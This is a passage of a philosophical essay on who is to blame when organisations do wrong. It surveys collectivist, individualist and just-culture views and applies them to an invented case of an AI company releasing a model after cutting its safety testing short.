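In *From Moral Agency to Collective Wrongs*, the philosopher Marion Smiley explains that collective responsibility in the strict sense belongs to the group and cannot be divided among its members. For example, we can blame a bank for forging signatures without calling its receptionist a forger. Collectivism about organisations therefore need not involve blaming people for what others have done, the idea that outraged the philosopher H. D. Lewis. In 1948 he called collective responsibility "barbarous" and held that only individuals bear moral responsibility.

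Lewis also thought that people are guilty only of conduct they themselves considered wrong. That would make it hard to blame a company for much, but it would also excuse every manager who sincerely saw nothing wrong with skipping a test.

Jan Narveson argued in 2002 that only individuals can literally bear full responsibility, because only they can be moral agents. Some defenders of collective responsibility reply that people often blame and resent groups. Smiley rightly finds this weak, since people could be mistaken, and someone who is angry with a company may really be angry with its managers. A better reply uses List's definition of moral agency as the capacity to make moral judgements about one's choices and to be guided by them. A company can have procedures for both, but whether a particular company does depends on how it is organised, so Narveson's claim may hold only for some companies.

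A critic can still object that these procedures do not amount to a mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Matthew Baddorf argues that having a mind requires consciousness and that groups are not conscious, so they are the wrong things to hold responsible. Defenders of collective responsibility have answered this in at least three incompatible ways.

- List agrees that groups are not conscious. He concludes that they have no basic moral rights of their own, but he does not make consciousness a condition of responsibility.
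- Smiley agrees with the critics that groups cannot act or intend in the sense that the usual notion of moral responsibility requires. She rejects that notion, which she traces to Kant, and would ask instead whether groups can produce bad things and be blamed for them.
- Collins thinks that blame does require something like sentience, and that groups get it from their members.

In *Group Blameworthiness and Group Rights*, Collins objects that complex machines can also meet List and Pettit's three conditions. Yet we do not blame machines, Collins argues, because they lack sentience, and one function of blame is to make the wrongdoer feel remorse. An organisation can feel guilt when its members feel guilty in their roles. In *I, Volkswagen*, Collins argues that an organisation's moral self-awareness can, under certain conditions, be located in a single member.

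This probably does not answer the critics, who can say that the remorse belongs to the member and that the organisation itself feels nothing. List's reply seems better for most purposes. When people blame a company, they usually want it to admit what it did, compensate the victims and change how it works, and it can do all of this without feeling anything. Anyone who thinks blame is pointless unless the wrongdoer suffers needs Collins's account, or must give up blaming companies.

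The most practical objection is that blaming an organisation is unfair to its innocent members. Stephen Sverdlik wrote in 1987 that it would be unfair to blame a person for a result they did not intend. Collectivists can repeat that they are blaming the organisation and not the person. This is true, but a fine on the organisation may still lower the dividends or wages of people who had never heard of the offence.

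*Who Does Wrong When an Organisation Does Wrong?*, an earlier chapter by Collins, treats members as part-authors of the organisation's wrong, excused only if they use their role to signal that they disavow it. That is harsh on a cleaner who knew nothing about the decision. In the more lenient 2023 book, Collins argues that some wrongs implicate only a few members, and that members should bear the costs in proportion to how far they are implicated. This is a fairer principle, though a court that fines a company has little control over who ends up paying.

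### How the law came to hold companies guilty

The car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized in 1987 just after leaving Zeebrugge for Dover. The crew had left the bow doors open, and almost 200 people died. The official inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the operating company. Pettit used the case to argue for corporate responsibility. In List's account, the law had no agent to blame and so treated the deaths like the result of a natural disaster.

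Prosecutors charged the company and seven individuals with manslaughter, and the judge accepted that a company could commit that crime. But English law required prosecutors to prove that someone senior enough to count as the company's "directing mind" was personally guilty. They could not add together the lesser failings of several people, which made the widespread sloppiness almost irrelevant. In 1990 the judge directed the jury to acquit the company.

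Under the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, an organisation is now guilty of an offence if the way its activities are managed or organised causes a death in the United Kingdom and amounts to a gross breach of a duty of care it owed to the person who died. The prosecution need not prove that any individual is guilty. The jury may consider whether attitudes, policies, systems or accepted practices in the organisation encouraged a failure to comply with health and safety law, so its safety culture can be evidence against it. The Act only partly reflects the collectivist view, because the conduct of senior management must be a substantial element of the breach, and faults lower down are not enough by themselves.

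Australia's federal Criminal Code of 1995 refers to culture more directly. If a crime requires intention, knowledge or recklessness, a prosecutor can establish that element by proving that the company had a corporate culture that encouraged or tolerated the offence, or failed to maintain one that required compliance. The Code defines corporate culture as "an attitude, policy, rule, course of conduct or practice" within the company or the relevant part of it.

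Collins is unimpressed by the culture provision because an employee, agent or officer must still have done the prohibited act, and because prosecutors have rarely used the provision, so nobody is sure how courts would interpret it. Collins slightly overstates the point in concluding that in Australia corporate crimes generally exist only where individual crimes exist. For crimes of negligence, the Code lets a court consider the conduct of several employees together and find the company negligent even if none of them was, which the English court refused to do in the ferry case.

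These laws do not prove that companies are moral agents, since a legislature can find it useful to punish companies without having a view on whether they are. List thinks the law should go further and require organisations in high-stakes fields to show, before they receive a licence, that they have procedures that make them fit to be held responsible. The proposal solves a problem for the collectivist view. If a ferry company is too disorganised to form or act on moral judgements, then by List's own conditions it is not responsible for the deaths it causes, and disorganisation would become an excuse. Under List's proposal, such a company would not have been licensed to run ferries.

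### Is the AI company to blame for the release?

On this view the invented company is responsible for the release. It had a procedure for deciding, and whether to release a model after a quarter of the planned testing was plainly a moral question. It could also have rejected the release, and the model would then have stayed in the company and not caused the harm. So the company caused the harm even by the ordinary test, though by that test no single member of the committee did.

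The strongest argument for blaming the company concerns knowledge. The committee may never have heard about the anomaly, which would give its members at least a partial excuse. The company's excuse is weaker, because List requires only that an agent had the relevant information or reasonable access to it, and one of the company's own engineers had seen the anomaly and told a manager. If the warning went no further, the company's arrangements for passing on bad news failed.

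The voting paradox does not arise here, because all four members voted for what the company did. The case for blaming the company depends on combining the shortened test, the board's bonus and the warning that may have been lost, which all occurred in different parts of the company. On Collins's account, the company may also be to blame for caring more about its release date than about safety. One shortened test is weak evidence of a character trait, but the bonus makes the charge more plausible, and a record of earlier cuts would strengthen it further.

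Blaming the company does not absolve anyone in it. List holds that individuals can be responsible for carrying out a group's decisions, for authorising them, or for designing the organisation that made them. In this case the committee approved the release, the board oversaw the company and set the bonus, and somebody designed a release process in which an engineer's warning could get no further than a line manager.

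## The view that only individual members are responsible

Individualists take a statement such as "the company released an unsafe model" as shorthand for what particular people in the company did. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Max Weber argued in 1914 that groups cannot think or form intentions of their own. R. S. Downie added in 1969 that blame requires a faulty moral decision, which only an individual can make. Downie's claim is hard to reconcile with List and Pettit's voting examples, in which a company can reach a decision that most of its managers reject. A stronger argument for individualism is that careful investigators can often find people at fault in an organisation, and that those people escape too easily when the organisation is blamed instead.

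### Blaming the top or blaming everyone

Thompson's 1980 article opposed two common ways of assigning responsibility. One is the hierarchical model, in which whoever is highest in the chain of authority answers for everything that happens below. The main objection, according to a student summary, Wikisum's *Thompson*, is that superiors have only imperfect control over their subordinates, so it is wrong to hold them morally responsible for whatever their subordinates do. Thompson later also described a familiar ritual in which a political leader "takes responsibility" and suffers few consequences, while the search for anyone else at fault often stops.

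The collective model blames the whole group, or everyone in it equally. Thompson objects that this makes all the members guilty or excuses them all, whatever each of them did. A manager who fought a bad policy would be judged the same as one who pushed it through. In *Personal Responsibility and Public Integrity*, a review of Thompson's book on political ethics, Dobel (1988) lists some ordinary judgements that Thompson defends against this model. For instance, people who protest against a policy are less responsible than those who promote it, and people are more responsible the more they know.

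Thompson's objection works against anyone who blames only the organisation, but not against List or Collins, who blame individuals as well. Thompson is willing to fine or condemn organisations, and doubts that it matters much in practice whether they are moral agents. Thompson adds to the individualist case by showing that the ordinary test for blame, based on causation, ignorance and compulsion, excuses far fewer officials than they suppose.

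### Testing the excuses

Thompson rejects the excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla can each approve a shipment that all three know to be dangerous, and Ana approves it. She says Ben would have approved it if she had refused. This excuses Ana only if Ben would have been responsible in her place. But if Ben had approved it, he could have said the same of Carla, and Carla could have said the same of Ana. So if the excuse works for one of them, it works for all three, and nobody would be responsible for a shipment that any of them would knowingly have approved.

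This argument assumes that somebody must be responsible, and a person who believes in responsibility gaps might accept that nobody is. That is plausible for List's stampede, where nobody did anything wrong, but not here, because Ana knowingly approved something dangerous. Ben's willingness to do the same doesn't excuse Ana, though it does count against him.

A related plea is that someone else would have done worse. Thompson's example, according to Wikisum, is the Nazi officer Kurt Gerstein, who stayed in his post to stop a worse man from taking it. This plea is a justification, since the official claims to have done the right thing, and it requires good evidence about the likely replacement. Thompson also considered "It's not my job", and accepted it from people whose posts were far removed from the events. Advisers cannot automatically use it just because someone else made the final decision.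 Their blame depends on how much influence they had.

Ignorance is not an excuse if it was negligent or deliberate, as when an executive avoids being told things so that they can later deny knowing them. Thompson thinks the standard of negligence should depend partly on how important the outcome is to society and on whether blame would deter people. Deterrence is a doubtful criterion, because blame that deters people may still fall on someone who does not deserve it. Importance is a better criterion, since someone who approves an AI model that could harm many people should ask more questions beforehand than someone who approves a new office printer.

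The usual reply to "I had no choice" is that some choice remained. Thompson says that government regulators may have had to let oil companies take the greater risks of drilling in deep water, but they had the authority to insist on a matching investment in safety. Sometimes the person also helped to create the bad options. Abe Beame inherited a fiscal crisis when he became mayor of New York, and Thompson did not blame him for what he had to do to control it. But Beame had earlier been the city's budget director and its controller, and Dobel reports that Thompson thought he deserved a large share of the blame for the accounting practices that had led to the crisis.

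### Ludwig's factor model

The philosopher Kirk Ludwig (2019), in *From Individual to Collective Responsibility*, defends a stricter individualism than Thompson's. On Ludwig's "factor model", any claim that a group is morally responsible must reduce to claims about its members' responsibility, "with none left over for the group per se".

Ludwig defends this view by arguing that blame is supposed to give someone a moral reason to behave differently, and that a group's behaviour changes only if its members change theirs. If a company could be to blame when none of its members were, blaming it would put no moral pressure on anyone. Ludwig weakens this argument in later work by allowing that members may have a forward-looking duty to correct whatever led to a harm, even when no individual is culpable for it. If so, blaming a company could give its members a reason to act even though none of them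 was at fault.

Ludwig's longer argument uses cases to show how blame passes to members. In one, ten men agree to beat someone to death, and each man's blows are necessary but not sufficient. Ludwig concludes that each man is as much to blame as if he had acted alone, because each intended the death and acted to bring it about. If blame were proportional to contribution, each would answer for a tenth of a death, and a killer could reduce his share by recruiting more helpers. Each man did rely on the others, but a lone gunman also relies on things outside his control, such as the gun working.

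The harm need not be intended. In another of Ludwig's cases, an aquarium hires ten men to fill a tank with buckets of water and offers them a bonus if they finish by noon. They notice that a toddler has fallen in, but they carry on and the child drowns. Each man is fully to blame. But blame can stay separate when people independently cause smaller harms that add up to a larger one. If twenty bystanders each take $1,000 from an overturned armoured car, each answers for $1,000, not $20,000.

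Ludwig then changes the beating so that any nine men's blows would have been enough. No single man's blows were now necessary for the death, but all ten men are still fully to blame. Otherwise a gang could escape blame by using more violence than it needed. This differs from Ana's excuse, because nobody would have replaced a man who dropped out. Ludwig blames all ten partly because each man's blows were a necessary part of the beating that actually killed the victim, even if a slightly weaker one would also have killed him. He also holds every member of a firing squad responsible when one of them, chosen at random, receives a blank so that each can think he did not fire a fatal shot. The man with the blank is responsible because he joined the others in intending the death.

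The argument is convincing for gangs, whose members all know what they are doing and want the same result. But it implies that a man who landed one weak blow is as much to blame for the death as the man who landed twenty hard ones. Thompson (2004), in *The Problem of Many Hands*, instead allows that one official can be more responsible than another for the same outcome. People in an organisation also differ in what they know and what their jobs are, so Ludwig gives a separate account of them.

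### How blame follows people's jobs

Ludwig (2025), in *Responsibility Magnets and Shelters in Institutional Action*, calls a role a "magnet" if it attracts individual blame for what the institution does. A role is a "shelter" if the person in it is presumed innocent unless there is a special reason to think otherwise.

The explanation depends on trust. Suppose Adrian carefully chooses Blair to manage his savings, and Blair secretly invests them in a protection racket. Adrian legally owns the investment, but Blair is to blame for it because Blair had promised to act responsibly on Adrian's behalf. Chief executives make a similar promise to everyone in their company when they accept the job. If a chief executive orders drilling beside a state park without assessing the risk of an oil spill, that executive is to blame for the damage, and employees who had no reason to expect it are not.

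| Role | What the person does | When the person is to blame |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-making | Commits the organisation to a course of action | The decision leads to harm that the person foresaw or should have foreseen |
| Oversight | Vets appointments and monitors how people do their jobs | Careless vetting or monitoring leads to harm that proper care would have prevented |
| Research | Establishes the facts that others rely on | An error the person should have caught contributes to a harmful decision |
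| Compliance | Carries out other people's decisions | The person knows, or has information that makes it reasonably clear, that the task risks harm |

A careless supervisor is no excuse for a careless employee. Both are to blame, and neither reduces the other's blame.

Ludwig limits this scheme to organisations that people can reasonably expect to respond to moral considerations. Someone who knowingly and freely joins a company whose leaders ignore such considerations is to blame for joining, and loses much of the protection the scheme offers. The scheme is good for locating blame among members, but because Ludwig sets responsibility gaps aside in this account, it does not establish that some member is always to blame.

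### Miller on shared ends and lost votes

The philosopher Seumas Miller reaches a similar position starting from joint action, in which people do different things for a shared end. Miller (2011), in *Collective Responsibility, Epistemic Action and Climate Change*, describes what organisations do as several layers of joint action, and says that a team of scientists trying to discover something also acts jointly. In an AI company, engineers testing a model could form one layer and the committee that votes on its release another.

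Miller calls this kind of voting procedure a joint mechanism. Skerker (2013) explains in *Seeking a Variable Standard of Individual Moral Responsibility in Organizations* that each member is fully responsible for their own vote. The members are also jointly responsible for the result, meaning that each answers for it, but only if the others do too. The committee is not needed as a further agent to bear the responsibility.

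More controversially, Miller holds that members who lose a vote are also responsible for the result, because by taking part they made it their aim that the majority's choice go ahead. Skerker objects that a member who votes against a policy wants it defeated, and only accepts that the vote should be fair. In ordinary cases, such a member also could not decently escape blame by sabotaging a fair vote, because people who expect others to accept defeat must accept it themselves. On Miller's view, people could therefore safely avoid blame for policies they oppose only by staying off committees.

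Ludwig is also reluctant to blame people who vote against a harmful decision. He compares them to people who push back against a boulder that others are trying to push off a cliff and onto a house. Skerker and Ludwig seem right about the vote itself. But if an outvoted member then helps to carry out a dangerous decision, that is a separate act, and the earlier vote does not excuse it.

### Kutz on taking part without making a difference

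Most people assume that they answer for a harm only if they made a difference to it and could have controlled whether it happened. The philosopher Christopher Kutz argues in *Complicity* (2000) that we need a richer account, because in many of the worst harms no single participant makes a difference. Levine explains in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* that, under Kutz's principle, people who intentionally take part in what others do are accountable for it, however little their own part matters.

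The main example is the Allied firebombing of Dresden in the Second World War. About 8,000 men flew in 1,000 aircraft. If one aircraft had not flown, just as many people would have died, so every crew member could truthfully say he made no difference. Under Kutz's principle, they are accountable anyway because they took part. Levine would not accuse them of homicide, but thinks they owe regret, remembrance and self-scrutiny that someone who stayed at home does not.

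This verdict is milder than full blame for every death, and it seems to better fit people with small parts in very large operations. Kutz's principle adds to ordinary responsibility, so someone who directly causes a harm answers for that too. Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, considers the principle an attractive starting point for wrongs such as genocide, where no single contributor is guilty of the whole, but thinks it needs expanding.

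It is hard to decide what counts as taking part. One of Kutz's opening examples is helping to design a car that the manufacturer knowingly sells with a dangerously defective fuel system. A designer who knew about the defect plainly took part in the wrong. A seat designer who knew nothing about it helped make the car, but it is much less clear that they took part in selling a dangerous one. Kutz, as Skerker reads him, would hold even this designer accountable to some degree, because employees intentionally shape their work to fit their company. Ignorance and a lack of alternatives reduce employees' accountability but do not remove it.

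### Are ordinary employees to blame?

The most serious practical objection to individualism is that it blames ordinary employees for decisions they could not influence. Skerker gives the example of an accountant who processes a corrupt deal when nothing in the figures looks wrong. People who read maps or fuel aircraft before an airstrike may not know the target. If membership were enough for blame, people could avoid blame only by never joining an organisation, because even good organisations sometimes do harm.

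Individualists can reply that membership of an organisation is not enough to make someone responsible for what it does. Skerker would hold employees responsible for a particular collective action only if they knew about it and meant to contribute to it. He would also blame those who learn of an unjust action and keep contributing. Applied strictly, this standard could excuse an employee who suspects an unjust action but deliberately avoids asking about it.

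Ludwig's shelter handles that employee better. It protects people who carry out a task under someone else's direction if they are entitled to rely on that person and have no information that makes the risk of harm reasonably clear. The accountant meets these conditions, but the employee who avoids asking may not. *Costly authority and transferred responsibility* (2021) similarly argues that when soldiers follow a legitimate authority's orders, responsibility for the unintended results passes to the authority in some special cases. Ludwig's reply answers the objection for most employees without depending on that argument. The objection still applies to Kutz's broader view, unless being "accountable" involves only the regret and self-scrutiny that Levine describes.

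Even members with little influence have some. Thompson holds that people who know about a wrong but lack the power to stop it should still try to persuade those who can. Dobel mentions Ernest Fitzgerald, an Air Force budget analyst who exposed cost overruns on the C-5A aircraft and persisted after harassment and a transfer. Few employees could fairly be blamed for doing less than Fitzgerald, but many could raise a concern a second time.

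### Who is to blame for the AI company's release?

An individualist would first ask who shortened the safety test. In the invented case, "the company" did, but some person or group must have made that decision or let it happen. Whoever it was made harm more likely and deserves blame for it, unless they had a good reason to think one week was enough.

If the four committee members knew that the test had lasted only a week, all four are to blame for the release. On Ludwig's account, each member of a unanimous committee is as blameworthy as a sole decision-maker would be, so the chief executive's three votes make no difference. Thompson's approach allows us to judge the chief executive more severely, depending on what authority adds to a person's share of responsibility. Miller would hold the four jointly responsible, and the dispute about outvoted members does not arise because the decision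 was unanimous.

The head of research and the head of product might say that they relied on the head of safety's judgement. That would normally be a fair excuse, but the missing three weeks gave them a reason to doubt that judgement. The head of safety can correctly say that one vote out of seven could not have stopped the release. That would have been a good defence if the head of safety had voted against the release and lost, but it is a poor defence of voting in favour, especially since the others probably took that vote as expert reassurance.

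The engineer is mostly not to blame. Telling the line manager was a reasonable first step, and the engineer could rely on the manager to pass the warning on, unless there were signs that the manager had not. An engineer who later learned that the release was going ahead with the anomaly unexplained should have told someone else. Kutz would probably still hold the engineer accountable to a small degree for taking part in the company's work.

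The line manager has no vote but could be one of the people most to blame. If the manager ignored the warning, the committee never received information that might have changed its decision. If the manager passed the warning to a committee member, that member voted for release knowing about the anomaly, and the manager has a good defence.

The board oversaw the people who chose to release the model, and it gave them a financial reason to hurry. Directors should have known that a bonus tied to the release date would make shortcuts more likely, so they are to blame for the bonus and for any failure to check its effects. This does not reduce the committee members' blame. The board is also a group, so an individualist would have to find out which directors supported the bonus and which, if any, objected.

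## The view that accidents should be studied without assigning blame

Collectivists and individualists disagree about whom to blame for an accident, but many safety specialists would prefer investigators not to blame anyone. This is mainly because they think looking for culprits makes it harder to find out what happened and to stop it happening again. Few of them think that nobody ever deserves blame, so someone could accept Ludwig's account of who is to blame and still want investigators to leave that question alone.

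### Why removing one person may change nothing

James Reason compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. As *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* explains, each barrier against harm has holes that open and close at random, and an accident happens when the holes line up. The last hole may be a mistake by a nurse or pilot, while the others are weaknesses that nobody had noticed. Reason later added that a poor culture is especially likely to line up the holes because it affects every barrier at once. For example, a company that is always in a hurry may both shorten its tests and ignore warnings.

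Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), objects even to looking for a "root cause". *Safety-III* (Leveson, 2026) describes a real case in which a nurse did not give a patient a drug before surgery, and the patient suffered as a result. This kind of surgery was new to the hospital, and similar operations had not required the drug. Nobody had told the nurse about the change, the usual handover between doctor and nurse did not cover it, and the electronic record did not show whose job it was to give the drug. Everyone thought someone else was giving it. An investigator who traced the events backwards might stop at the nurse and miss these other causes.

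The same thing happened three times before investigators used Leveson's methods to identify these conditions. If the hospital had dismissed the first nurse, the next one would have had the same incomplete instructions.

A second example, from New Zealand, is less clear. Prosecutors charged a surgeon with manslaughter after three patients died. Dekker and Leveson, in *The systems approach to medicine*, point out that the surgeon had to operate with help from medical students because the hospital had no competent assistants. They argue that most surgeons would have struggled there, so the prosecution did not solve the problem. But Dekker had earlier mentioned, in *Just culture* (2008), a professional college's finding that the surgeon had managed seven cases incompetently. If the college was right, better staffing alone might not have protected later patients.

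### How blame keeps people quiet

People who expect punishment have a reason to hide their mistakes, and an organisation cannot correct mistakes it does not know about. Dekker cites a 50% drop in incident reports after Dutch air traffic controllers were prosecuted over a near miss. That is only one case, but others fit it. After a 1995 air crash in New Zealand, prosecutors obtained the cockpit voice recording for a manslaughter case against the pilots, and other pilots soon began disabling their recorders. After a pipeline exploded in Washington State in 1999, several of the operator's employees refused to answer safety investigators' questions because federal prosecutors were running their own inquiry.

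People can also keep quiet about mistakes out of habit. One anaesthetist meant to take a drug from a drawer to reverse a patient's paralysis but took out more of the paralysing drug, because the two vials had the same yellow labels and caps. The patient was unharmed. The anaesthetist's colleagues then admitted that they had made the same mistake and had never spoken up about it.

After a 1996 airliner fire that killed 110 people, the editor of an aviation magazine argued that workers should have some fear of prosecution for not doing their jobs correctly. Dekker replies that threats deter people from reporting errors, not from making them. His reply is convincing for slips such as picking up the wrong vial, which nobody decides to do, but less so for shortcuts, which people choose.

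### How a just culture separates error from recklessness

Most safety specialists do not want to exempt every unsafe act from punishment. In *Engineering a Safety Culture*, Reason (1997) calls a "no-blame" culture neither feasible nor desirable, because a few unsafe acts, such as sabotage, deserve severe punishment, and staff would not respect a system that ignored them. He prefers a "just culture", in which people trust that they can report mistakes safely but also know which conduct is unacceptable.

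David Marx, an engineer and lawyer, popularised a version of this idea in American hospitals. In PSNet's *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD* (2007), he distinguishes three kinds of behaviour, and *Adverse event reporting and patient safety* gives the usual response to each.

| Behaviour | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Human error: the person did not mean to do it | A driver drifts above the speed limit without noticing | Redesign the system |
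| At-risk behaviour: the person takes a shortcut that seems acceptable | A nurse skips a second identity check because the patient is familiar | Coach the person |
| Reckless behaviour: the person consciously disregards a substantial risk | A driver takes the road drunk | Consider disciplinary action |

Reason's method is more detailed. An investigator applies these questions separately to each unsafe act.

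1. Did the person intend both the act and the harm? If so, it may be sabotage and a matter for the courts.
2. Had the person taken alcohol or unauthorised drugs? If so, they are seriously at fault, though less so if they took the drug for a medical condition.
3. Did the person knowingly break a safety procedure? If the procedure was available, workable and correct, the act may have been reckless. If not, the fault lies mainly with the system.
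4. Could an equally competent and well-motivated colleague have made the same error in the same circumstances? If so, the person is probably blameless. Reason takes this "substitution test" from Neil Johnston.
5. If a colleague would have done better, had the organisation trained and selected the person properly? If it had, the error may have been negligent. If it had not, the person is largely blameless.

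A blameless person with a history of unsafe acts may still need more training or a different job. The technician whose faulty wiring contributed to the Clapham Junction rail crash would fail the substitution test, since a properly trained colleague would have done the work correctly, but James Reason considers him largely blameless because he was mostly self-taught and had little supervision. Reason estimates, from experience and not from a count, that 90% or more of unsafe acts are blameless.

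The substitution test looks like Ana's excuse, which Thompson rejects, that someone else would have approved the shipment. Johnston's test differs because it concerns a colleague who is trying to do the job well, not one who would knowingly approve something dangerous. But the test becomes unreliable when a whole workplace has bad habits. Marx estimates that doctors on their rounds follow hand-washing standards only about half the time, so a jury of peers judging a doctor who failed to wash might honestly say they would have done the same.

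Marx also wants organisations to judge people's choices and ignore the outcome. A surgeon who recklessly skips a safety check should face the same consequences whether or not the patient is harmed. Marx holds the surgeon accountable for the choice and the organisation for the harm. This is a sensible rule for discipline, because luck often determines whether a shortcut hurts anyone. It leaves open whether the surgeon is also morally responsible for the injury, as Thompson and Ludwig would say.

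### Who decides which side of the line someone is on

Dekker thinks these schemes leave out the hardest part, which is deciding whether a particular act fits the algorithm's definition of recklessness. A person has to make that decision. The European Union told its member states not to prosecute people who report aviation incidents, except for gross negligence. Each state's own courts then decide whether an act was grossly negligent, so a controller considering whether to file a report cannot be sure of protection.

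Dekker goes further and argues that nothing is culpable in itself. On his view, people make an act culpable by choosing to describe it as a crime, when they could have described it as a training or staffing problem. This claim is too strong. Investigators do have to use judgement to decide whether care was "reasonable", but some judgements fit the facts better than others. An act can also be both a crime and a sign of poor training. These objections don't affect Dekker's more modest point that it matters who makes the judgement.

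In PSNet's *In Conversation With… Sidney Dekker, MA, MSc, PhD* (2013), Dekker describes research by Terry von Thaden in American hospitals, which found that doctors typically thought just-culture procedures produced fair outcomes, while nurses typically thought they did not. Dekker therefore wants the panels that judge conduct to include people from different levels of the hierarchy. For example, an operating-theatre nurse should help to judge a surgeon's conduct. This would partly address the worry, which Silbey shares, that powerful people use talk of safety to blame their subordinates.

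*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) summarises Dekker's advice for setting up such a process. The organisation should first design a procedure that is separate from performance reviews, makes clear how judgements are reached and allows appeals. It should then decide who takes part and who chooses the participants, so that senior managers do not just appoint people who agree with them.

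Courts and professional bodies can still intervene. In some countries a judge reviews a prosecutor's case before it can proceed, and others place a specialist prosecutor inside the aviation regulator. The specialist will understand the work better, but a regulator whose poor oversight contributed to an accident has an interest in blaming the pilot.

Dekker would also abolish suspensions and financial penalties after an incident, and offer support to the people involved. He cites Kimberly Hiatt, a nurse in Seattle who gave a child an overdose of calcium chloride. The child died, though the death later proved difficult to connect to the overdose. The hospital dismissed Hiatt. She got her nursing licence back only on harsh conditions, and killed herself seven months after the dismissal.

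### Do people report more when they fear less?

The most encouraging figures come from British Airways, which told its flight crew that it would not normally discipline anyone for an incident they reported. It reserved discipline for actions that no reasonably prudent employee with the same training and experience would have taken. According to Reason, the number of reports per period more than trebled between 1990, when the reporting system began, and 1995. Between the first half of 1993 and the first half of 1995, the number of reports in the two highest risk categories fell by two-thirds.

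The airline received more reports and fewer serious ones, as one would hope, but a simple before-and-after comparison cannot show the effect of the disciplinary policy alone. Reason gives no figures for a similar airline without the policy. Reporting was compulsory, reports to a new system would probably have increased anyway, and the airline classified the risks itself. It also scanned its flight recorders for unsafe events and, from 1992, sent pilots a confidential questionnaire.

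Better reporting does not always reduce accidents. In a Swedish study that Reason describes, a new incident-reporting scheme led workers to suggest more improvements, but the accident rate did not fall significantly. When a follow-up added training in recognising critical incidents, the severity of injuries fell by 56%, but accidents remained as frequent as before.

A policy can also improve people's opinion of a workplace more than their experience of it. *Learning in radiation oncology* compares staff surveys from before and after a department introduced a new system for learning from incidents. The share who believed that the department had a no-blame culture rose from 83% in 2019 to 92% in 2021. But the share who had seen or suffered negative consequences of reporting also rose, from 20% to 23%. Only about 70 people took part in each survey, so the smaller change may be due to chance.

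Stronger studies are scarce. *Leadership and Organizational Responses After Patient Safety Incidents*, a systematic review, found no study that prospectively measured how often staff reported incidents. There is good reason to think that harsh punishment makes people hide mistakes, but much less evidence about how far a just culture reverses this or how many accidents it prevents.

### The 9/11 Commission names no culprits

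The official investigation into the attacks of 11 September 2001 shows what can go wrong when investigators avoid blame. The US Congress set up a commission of ten Democrats and Republicans, who reported in 2004. They wrote that their aim was not "to assign individual blame" but to give a full account of events and identify lessons. One co-chair later gave a more political reason, saying that a list of culprits would have split the commission and destroyed its credibility.

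Thompson argues that this decision weakened the commission's recommendations. The most prominent failure in its report was a "failure of imagination", which can't be traced to anyone in particular. The commissioners also wrote that "information was not shared", without identifying who should have shared it. Would-be reformers of the agencies could not tell which offices had failed, or whether the fault lay with the office or the person who held it.

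For example, the counterterrorism adviser Richard Clarke had less direct access to President Bush than to President Clinton. Clarke accused Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, of not taking the threat seriously. A better adviser might be the remedy if Rice neglected a duty, but a new adviser would face the same problem if the structure of the White House kept warnings from the president. Thompson argues that an investigator has to examine individual decisions to tell which explanation is right.

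This is a strong objection to vague reports, but a weaker one to reports that avoid blame. Thompson himself says that reformers need to know who did what in order to redesign roles, not to punish anyone. The later commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill did not try to assign specific blame either, but it traced the blowout to identifiable mistakes by three named companies. The 9/11 Commission's reticence also cannot explain everything that happened to its proposals. Its recommendation for a single National Intelligence Director was already specific, but it was not fully carried out, because the post was created without the power over budgets and staff that it needed.

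### Can there be accountability without blame?

Leveson's method for analysing accidents avoids the commission's vagueness. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, investigators list each component's safety responsibilities and the unsafe actions it took, then explain the circumstances and mistaken beliefs behind those actions. Investigators applying the method to the 2001 attacks would have asked what senior officials at FBI headquarters were supposed to do with warnings from field officers, and why they repeatedly ignored them. They would have identified an office and a decision without declaring anyone guilty.

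Dekker and Leveson also deny that studying systems excuses individuals. Surgeons remain responsible for operating safely, and others are responsible for giving them the staff and equipment to do so. In aviation, organisations check pilots' competence regularly instead of relying on each pilot to maintain it. Dobbe argues that this approach has helped structure individual accountability, though critics sometimes mistake it for a way of shifting accountability from people to the system.

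Dekker thinks accountability after an accident should mostly look forward. People should explain what happened, and the organisation should then decide who must fix the problem. This is useful, but it leaves out the consequences that accountability usually involves. If a manager explains a bad decision, promises to change and then does nothing, the manager has to face some sanction, or the promise means little. Thompson's proposal to name people who must monitor an organisation's structure also depends on being able to blame them if they fail.

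Dekker accepts punishment as a last resort, once an organisation has ruled out every reasonable systemic explanation. In practice, that condition may never be met. Robert Wachter, the doctor who interviewed him, worried that staff could refuse to wash their hands because they disliked the soap. Dekker replied that hospitals should ask how medical training produces such attitudes. That is worth asking, but the hospital also has to deal with a doctor who refuses to wash and is still treating patients.

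A similar problem arises higher up the organisation, because if pressure from managers helps excuse a nurse, pressure from directors may help excuse the managers, and pressure from investors may help excuse the directors. Dekker notes that managers can face the same conflicting goals as their staff. But a chief executive can often change the conditions a nurse has to work in. The argument against blame is therefore strongest for people who made honest mistakes in conditions they could not change, and weakest for people who knew about dangerous conditions and had the power to improve them.

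### How investigators would treat the AI company's release

On the systems view, investigators of the invented case would first ask why the people involved found a one-week test acceptable. They would probably find that the board's bonus made delay expensive and that the engineer had no reliable way to reach the committee. If the company dismissed the head of safety and changed nothing else, the next head of safety would still have only one vote and the same incentive to vote for release.

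The engineer should not be punished. Telling the line manager was the kind of report that a just culture is meant to encourage, and punishing the engineer for not doing more would teach others to say nothing. The company should instead give engineers a direct way to report to the committee.

How the company should treat the line manager depends on the missing facts. If the manager forgot to pass on the warning, that was human error, and the company should stop relying on one person's memory. If the manager routinely held back warnings that seemed minor, coaching would be the right response. If the manager understood that the anomaly was dangerous and hid it to protect the release date, that was reckless, and the manager could fairly face discipline.

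The committee's vote looks most like at-risk behaviour, especially if the company had shortened earlier tests without trouble. The vote would be reckless if the members knew that a week was too short to detect a serious danger and went ahead anyway. Under Marx's rule, the verdict would be the same even if the model had never harmed anyone.

The substitution test should not be enough to excuse the chief executive or the board. Other executives with the same bonus might well have voted for release, but the board chose the bonus, and the chief executive could have objected to it. Neither should decide whose conduct was unacceptable. A fair panel would include engineers and people from outside the company, and would examine the board's decision about the bonus as closely as the engineer's decision to tell only one person.

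## The view that a named officer should answer for culture

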